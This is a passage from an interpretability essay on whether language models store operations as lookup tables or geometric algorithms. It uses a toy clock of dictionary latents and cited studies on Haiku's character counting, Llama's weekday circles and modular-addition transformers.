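| Measure of similarity | Neighbouring tiles | Tiles six hours apart | Tiles twelve hours apart |
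|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine of decoder directions | 0.71 | 0 | −1 |
| Chance that one is on when the other is | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Ising coupling | positive | negative | negative |
| Attribution profiles | 0.83 | 0 | 0 |

All four measures link neighbouring tiles, so any of them could in principle group the tiles into the clock. Decoder cosine works well here partly because the tiles are close together on a perfect circle. Ringing would make it less reliable on Haiku's character-count curve.

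Each method returns a set of latents rather than an ordered family, and drawing an edge between two sets brings back the problem of the 1.85. But a good set makes the remaining work easier. Bhalla and colleagues tried three ways of recovering a curve from a group of latents. The best was projecting the model's activations onto the subspace spanned by the group's decoder directions. For days and colours, the resulting curves looked much like those obtained from labelled data.

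With a subspace for each family, the analyst can describe the connection by a small matrix instead of a single number. On the clock, let the first axis in both planes point at midnight and the second at 06:00. Adding three hours is then

R = [0.71, −0.71; 0.71, 0.71]

This matrix takes the point for 01:30, (0.92, 0.38), to the point for 04:30, (0.38, 0.92). It would also move every other time forward three hours, and its size is the same whether the dictionary has 16 latents or 160. For a curve like Haiku's character count, the matrix would be six by six.

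The source and target axes have to mean the same thing, but PCA chooses them separately for each family, according to where the data vary most. If the first target axis pointed at 03:00 and the second at 09:00, the same circuit would have the matrix [1, 0; 0, 1], and adding three hours would look like leaving the time unchanged. So a group found without labels still needs a few inputs with known values, such as sentences that mention midnight and 06:00, to line up the two planes. Two or three values are enough for a circle, far fewer than the manual procedure requires, but someone has to recognise that the variable is time before choosing them.

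## Telling a lookup table from a geometric algorithm

Regrouping the clock's tiles replaces 24 edges with one small matrix. The matrix describes the mechanism only if the model applies one rule to every hour. If the model stored separate facts that happened to follow a regular pattern, the matrix would only summarize a lookup table.

### Two ways to store an operation

A model that adds three hours to any of the 24 full hours could use a lookup table, which stores a separate answer t_x for each hour x. Each entry has its own parameters, so training could change the entry for 13:00 without changing the one for 14:00. A table for n values needs n entries.

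In a geometric algorithm, the answer is

answer(x) = D(M E(x))

where E(x) is the position of x on a curve, M is a map such as a rotation, and D reads the answer from the new position. The number of parameters in M doesn't depend on n, and none of them belongs to a single value of x. Changing the angle of a rotation changes the answer for every hour.

The positions can themselves be a stored list. If each hour is its own token, the model has to learn 24 positions, and this list also grows with the range. But every operation on hours uses the same positions, so moving one would disturb all of those operations.

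Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, draw a similar distinction for memorised facts. They treat each fact as a link between two items u and v in a network. In what they call associative memory, the model's score for the pair is Φ(u)ᵀ W Φ(v), where the vectors Φ are arbitrary and nearly perpendicular, and the matrix W contains one term for every link. In geometric memory, the score is Φ(u)·Φ(v), because training has arranged the vectors of items close together in the network to point in similar directions. The researchers expect geometric memory to make single facts harder to edit, since the facts depend on each other.

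### From edges to a table

A dense web of edges invites this argument:

1. The attribution graphs contain an edge for each pair of tiles that fire together.
2. Each edge is causally real, since suppressing its source changes its target by the predicted amount.
3. Therefore the model stores a table with an entry for each pair.

In the toy clock, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. Every weight equals cos(θ_j − θ_i − φ), and the model's only parameter is φ. Changing φ from 45 to 50 degrees changes all 64 weights, and no change to φ alters just one of them.

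The argument also assumes that the weights could vary independently. Experiments on single edges can't establish this, because they show that a weight has an effect, not what determined its value. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, replacing one lookup-table latent with another changed the last digit of the answer. This is good evidence that the model uses what the latent represents, but it doesn't show whether the model stores that table entry separately.

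Suppressing a latent has no effect on prompts where it doesn't fire. Suppressing a narrow tile can therefore harm only a few sums, even if one rotation determines all of the tile's weights. Narrow harm is thus also not evidence for a lookup table.

### From a curve to a computation

The opposite mistake starts from the geometry:

1. The model's activations for a variable lie on a curve.
2. Moving along the curve by the right amount would give the right answer.
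3. Therefore the model computes the answer by moving along the curve.

Llama-3.1-8B is the counterexample because it has circles for weekdays and months but adds ordinary numbers instead of rotating. *Arithmetic in the Wild* also reports that the model can't do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24, so its circle of twelve months evidently doesn't give it a general ability to add modulo 12.

A curve can form even when the training task involves no movement along it. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small neural networks only to recall which items are directly linked. The networks still arranged the items by their distance in the whole graph of links, so that a closed chain of items, for example, formed a loop. When they froze the item vectors at random positions, the networks learned the same links as a lookup. The loop was thus one way to memorise a list of neighbours, and training did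 not require the network to take several steps around it.

This second argument lacks evidence that the component producing the answer reads the position on the curve and treats all positions alike. The four tests below could provide such evidence, or evidence of the independence assumed in the first argument.

### Whether the weights depend only on the difference

If one rotation or shift determines the weights, the weight between two tiles depends only on how far apart they are. To test this, an analyst can sort both families of tiles by the variable, average the weights along each diagonal of the matrix, and calculate how much of the variation these averages explain. For the clock, they explain all of it. For an eight-by-eight table of random numbers, eight averages would explain about 11% by chance.

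Gurnee and colleagues came closest to running this test on a production model when they analyzed Haiku's boundary heads and found a steady offset between count and width. They used a probe for each of the 150 values rather than the dictionary's ten count latents. The choice matters because Haiku's tiles widen along the line, so the same offset in characters covers a larger part of a tile near the start than near the end. An analyst who compared tiles by their rank in the list could see irregular weights and wrongly conclude that the head has no single offset.

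A lookup table can also pass this test. Suppose a model stores "add three hours" entry by entry, with a weight of 1 for each correct input-output pair and 0 for the rest. These weights also depend only on the difference between input and output, because the task shifts every input by the same amount. The rank of the weight matrix can help distinguish the table from a rotation. The stored table has rank 8 with eight tiles and rank 16 with sixteen, while the rotation has rank 2 in both cases.

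The test becomes worthless if the analyst averages first and then checks how well the averages work. Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi (2026), in *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers*, demonstrate this on small transformers that add modulo 113. A common analysis keeps only the part of the activations that depends on the sum a + b. They prove that this is the same as averaging over all inputs with that sum:

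(Ph)(a, b) = (1/p) Σ_t h(a + t, b − t)

Here h is the activation or output for a pair of inputs, p is 113, and t runs from 0 to 112.

A pure memoriser, which gives the right answer for the 30% of pairs in its training set and a blank for all others, scores 100% after averaging. Each sum has 113 pairs, about 34 of them in the training set, and averaging spreads their correct answer to the other 79. Similarly, early in a real training run, one model got 95.14% of pairs right after averaging but only 0.30% of unseen pairs right without it.

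Scrambling the frequencies or phases of the averaged activations ruined the trained models' accuracy, but the memorisers were also sensitive to such changes. This sensitivity therefore does not prove that the trained models use a circular algorithm. The evidence for a shared rule has to come from how little the individual weights scatter around their diagonal averages before those averages replace them.

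### Values between the tiles and outside the range

Accuracy between tiles rules out only lookup tables that use one entry at a time. Suppose the clock, which adds three hours, has entries only for midnight, 03:00 and so on. If it always used the nearest entry, it would turn 01:30 into 03:00 or 06:00. But tiles overlap, so the entries for midnight and 03:00 can both fire at half strength, and their answers then average to 04:30, which is correct.

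Testing the model on cases it never saw in training is more demanding. In the runs that Janati and colleagues studied, accuracy on unseen pairs immediately revealed the memoriser, which the averaged score had hidden.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues built a harder version of this test. They used graphs of up to 50,000 items, in which many separate paths lead out from one central item. A transformer memorised every link and learned to name the first item on a path when given the last one, for 75% of the paths. They then tested it on the other paths.

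A model with only a lookup table would have to follow the links back one at a time, for up to ten steps, and no training example showed the steps in between. Yet the transformers named the correct first item with up to 100% accuracy. The vectors for the first and last items of a path had moved close together, so the model could find one from the other in a single step. Models with frozen vectors failed. This is the clearest experiment separating lookup from geometric storage, although it used artificial networks of links, not quantities in text.

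It is hard to know which inputs a language model hasn't seen. All 10,000 two-digit sums may well appear in the training data, so perfect accuracy on them doesn't distinguish a lookup table from a geometric algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues report that Haiku's boundary heads also work with other separators, such as double newlines and pipes. The part of the head that compares positions doesn't depend on what the other part copies, so the same comparison can be reused. This reuse doesn't show that the heads work at widths above 150 characters, the largest in the study.

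Failure outside the range is also ambiguous. A model could have a general rotation but no positions on its curve for larger values. Or the operation could work and a later step could fail, as when Llama adds correctly and then names the wrong month.

### Moving the whole representation

If the model reads a value from a position on a curve, changing one latent should be a poor way to change that value. Bhalla and colleagues argue that steering with single latents is often unreliable because it pushes the activation off the curve.

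In the clock example, suppose the time is 01:30 and we try to set it to noon by turning on the noon latent with an activation of 1. Its arrow points almost opposite to the current one, so the two nearly cancel. Their sum has a length of only 0.39 and points at about 06:45. A rotation by three hours then gives a weak 09:45 instead of the intended 15:00. A lookup table with a separate output for each answer would promote 15:00 alongside the original answer.

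Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared two ways of moving the whole representation. They gave Llama-3.1-8B questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, averaged the layer 28 activations for each answer, and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. They then replaced the activation with each of 50 points between one answer and another, either along the curve or along a straight line.

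The probability moved through the days in order along the curve, from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday. Along the straight line, it jumped between non-adjacent days, and near the middle unrelated words sometimes became more likely than any day. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) found a similar contrast when steering a language model towards a chosen probability distribution. Steering along a straight line took the model's predictions far from distributions of the intended width, while following the curve kept them closer.

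Wurgaft and colleagues also compared distances between answers on the curve with distances between the model's output probabilities:

| Task | Correlation, measured along the curve | Correlation, measured in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

These results show that the later layers read the answer from the curve, but not that the model computed the answer by moving along it. Layer 28 comes ten layers after Llama has added the numbers, so a lookup table that wrote its answers onto the same curve would produce the same results.

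The ordered transitions are also less surprising than they look, because the fitted curve runs from Monday to Wednesday through the average activation for Tuesday, so the model's output has to pass through "Tuesday". The reverse experiment avoids this problem because it doesn't use the fitted curve. The researchers searched for activations that would make the output change in the natural order, and found paths that bent in much the same way.

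To test for a rotation, an analyst would have to intervene before the operation and check that moving the input by a fixed amount moves the output by the same amount from every starting point. The changes to Haiku's character count come close to this test, but a complete set of tile weights would produce the same outcome.

### The shorter description at equal accuracy

If a rule gives the same answers as a table but uses far fewer numbers, it seems a better account of the model. For the clock, if we count the positions' coordinates, the geometric rule uses fewer numbers only when several operations share the curve. A table for adding three hours has 24 entries, while the rotation needs one angle plus two coordinates for each of the 24 positions, or 49 numbers. If the model can add any number of hours from 0 to 23, the table has 576 entries, and the geometric version needs 48 coordinates and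 24 angles, or 72 numbers.

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, instead measured length as the amount of computation needed to check a claim about a network's output on every input. Jason Gross and colleagues had proposed this measure earlier that year. Yip and colleagues applied it to one-layer transformers that add modulo 59 and have 512 neurons in their MLP layer. An analyst who doesn't understand that layer has to run it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. With a geometric account, which treats the neurons as samples of one formula, the analyst can derive a bound on the error by going through the weights once.

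For the four frequencies in their main model, this quick check guaranteed a relative error of at most 0.48 to 0.70, depending on the frequency. Running every input showed that the true error was only 0.03 to 0.05. Any guarantee below 1 is informative, so the short account captures something real about the layer. But even for a network this small, it doesn't yet match the accuracy of the full list, and Yip and colleagues say they don't completely understand why the formula works as well as it does.

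An analyst also can't assume that a model has adopted whichever mechanism has the shorter description. Noroozizadeh and colleagues calculate that, for a closed chain of items, a lookup takes at most twice as much storage as a geometric memory, and sometimes the same amount. In their small networks, the lookup was also much faster to learn, taking about two training steps compared with 100 for the geometry. The networks still ended up with the geometry, which they call an open puzzle.

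### Three hard cases

The entries in a lookup table can vary smoothly. Suppose a model stores the time of sunset in London for each day of the year as 365 separate entries. A few cosines would describe them well, and averaging two neighbouring entries would give a sensible value. They are still a table, because training could change the entry for 3 June without affecting the one for 4 June. The smooth pattern comes from the Earth's orbit, and the model just stores the resulting times. Only a test that changes what the model stores can show that the entries are a table, since they would otherwise look like the output of a formula.

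A ten-by-ten table of last digits is hard to classify for a different reason. Each of its 100 entries can change alone, so it meets the first part of the definition. But it doesn't grow with the range of inputs. The same entries give the last digit of 36 + 59 and of 4,036 + 7,059, just as a child can add long numbers with one memorised table and a rule for carrying. The table does grow with the number of possible digits, and in base 16 it would have 256 entries. So it is a table inside a larger algorithm, and it would be wrong to call the whole circuit either one.

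Haiku's addition circuit may have this structure. To find out whether its digit entries are separate, researchers could train the model to give a wrong last digit for 6 + 9 and then check 7 + 8. If the entries are separate, the model should still answer 7 + 8 correctly. If both sums use the same position on a circle, the error should spread to 7 + 8. The test could still mislead, because training might add a new exception without changing the original mechanism.

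The third case is a rotation made of thresholded units. Four of them can add three hours exactly:

| Unit centred on | Fires between | Writes an arrow at | Activation at 01:30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| midnight | 18:00 and 06:00 | 03:00 | 0.92 |
| 06:00 | midnight and noon | 09:00 | 0.38 |
| noon | 06:00 and 18:00 | 15:00 | 0 |
| 18:00 | noon and midnight | 21:00 | 0 |

Each activation is the cosine of the angle between the time and the unit's centre, or zero if the cosine is negative. The two active arrows add up to an arrow of length 1 at 04:30, and the method is equally exact at every other time of day.

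The same four units handle every minute of the day, so the number of units doesn't depend on how many times the model distinguishes. Someone who labelled each unit would still see a four-entry table, starting with "near midnight becomes 03:00". Training could have set each unit's arrow separately, and the units form a rotation only because every arrow points exactly three hours ahead of its unit's centre. An analyst can check this from the weights.

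Yip and colleagues checked such a rule in their networks. Each neuron responds most strongly at one angle and writes to another. In the main model, the second angle was almost exactly double the first (R² above 0.99). As a result, the neurons for one frequency k jointly approximate an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos k(a + b − c)

Each neuron supplies one thin slice of the integral over a full circle of angles φ. The result is largest when the candidate answer c equals a + b. Viewed one at a time, the neurons look like hundreds of arbitrary detectors, but they all follow the doubling rule.

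About half of the 151 networks trained from different random starts met the strict version of the test. In 100 of the 151, every neuron read and wrote the same main frequency, and in 78 of those 100, the angles also followed the doubling rule closely (R² above 0.9) at every important frequency.

### If both descriptions are true

One could argue that tiles and curves are dual descriptions of the same object. On this view, "table" and "algorithm" are two notations, and an analyst should use whichever is more convenient.

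The reply is right about any single run of the model. Apart from reconstruction error, both descriptions give the same activations and the same output, so no measurement of that run could favour one. But the claim that a model stores a table says more than a list of weights does. It says that the entries are independent, and this has consequences when something changes:

| Change | If the entries are independent | If one map fixes them all |
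|---|---|---|
| An analyst measures one row of the clock's weights | The other 56 weights remain unknown | The other 56 follow from the first eight |
| Further training corrects the answer for one hour by changing the operation | The other answers stay the same | The other answers move too |
| The model learns a position on the curve for a new value | The operation fails until the model learns a new entry | The operation works at once |

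Gurnee and colleagues used the geometry this way when the behaviour of one boundary head led them to predict others. They would have had no reason to look for the others if they had only had a list of the first head's weights.

An accurate list of tile weights therefore doesn't show that the model stores a lookup table. But a geometric description can omit real exceptions. For example, one of Haiku's character-count latents also responds to the space left on the line, which a single curve for the count would leave out.

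A model may also use both kinds of storage at once. Noroozizadeh and colleagues compared their transformers with a simpler network that has no room for a lookup table, and it arranged the items more neatly. They conjecture that transformers mix geometric memory with some lookup. If so, one map may explain only part of a web of tile edges, and it is useful to estimate how much. The scatter of the weights around their diagonal averages gives a rough upper limit on the separately stored part, provided the analyst places the tiles by value and the stored entries don't follow the rule. Interference between unrelated latents adds to the same scatter, so the true share could be much smaller.
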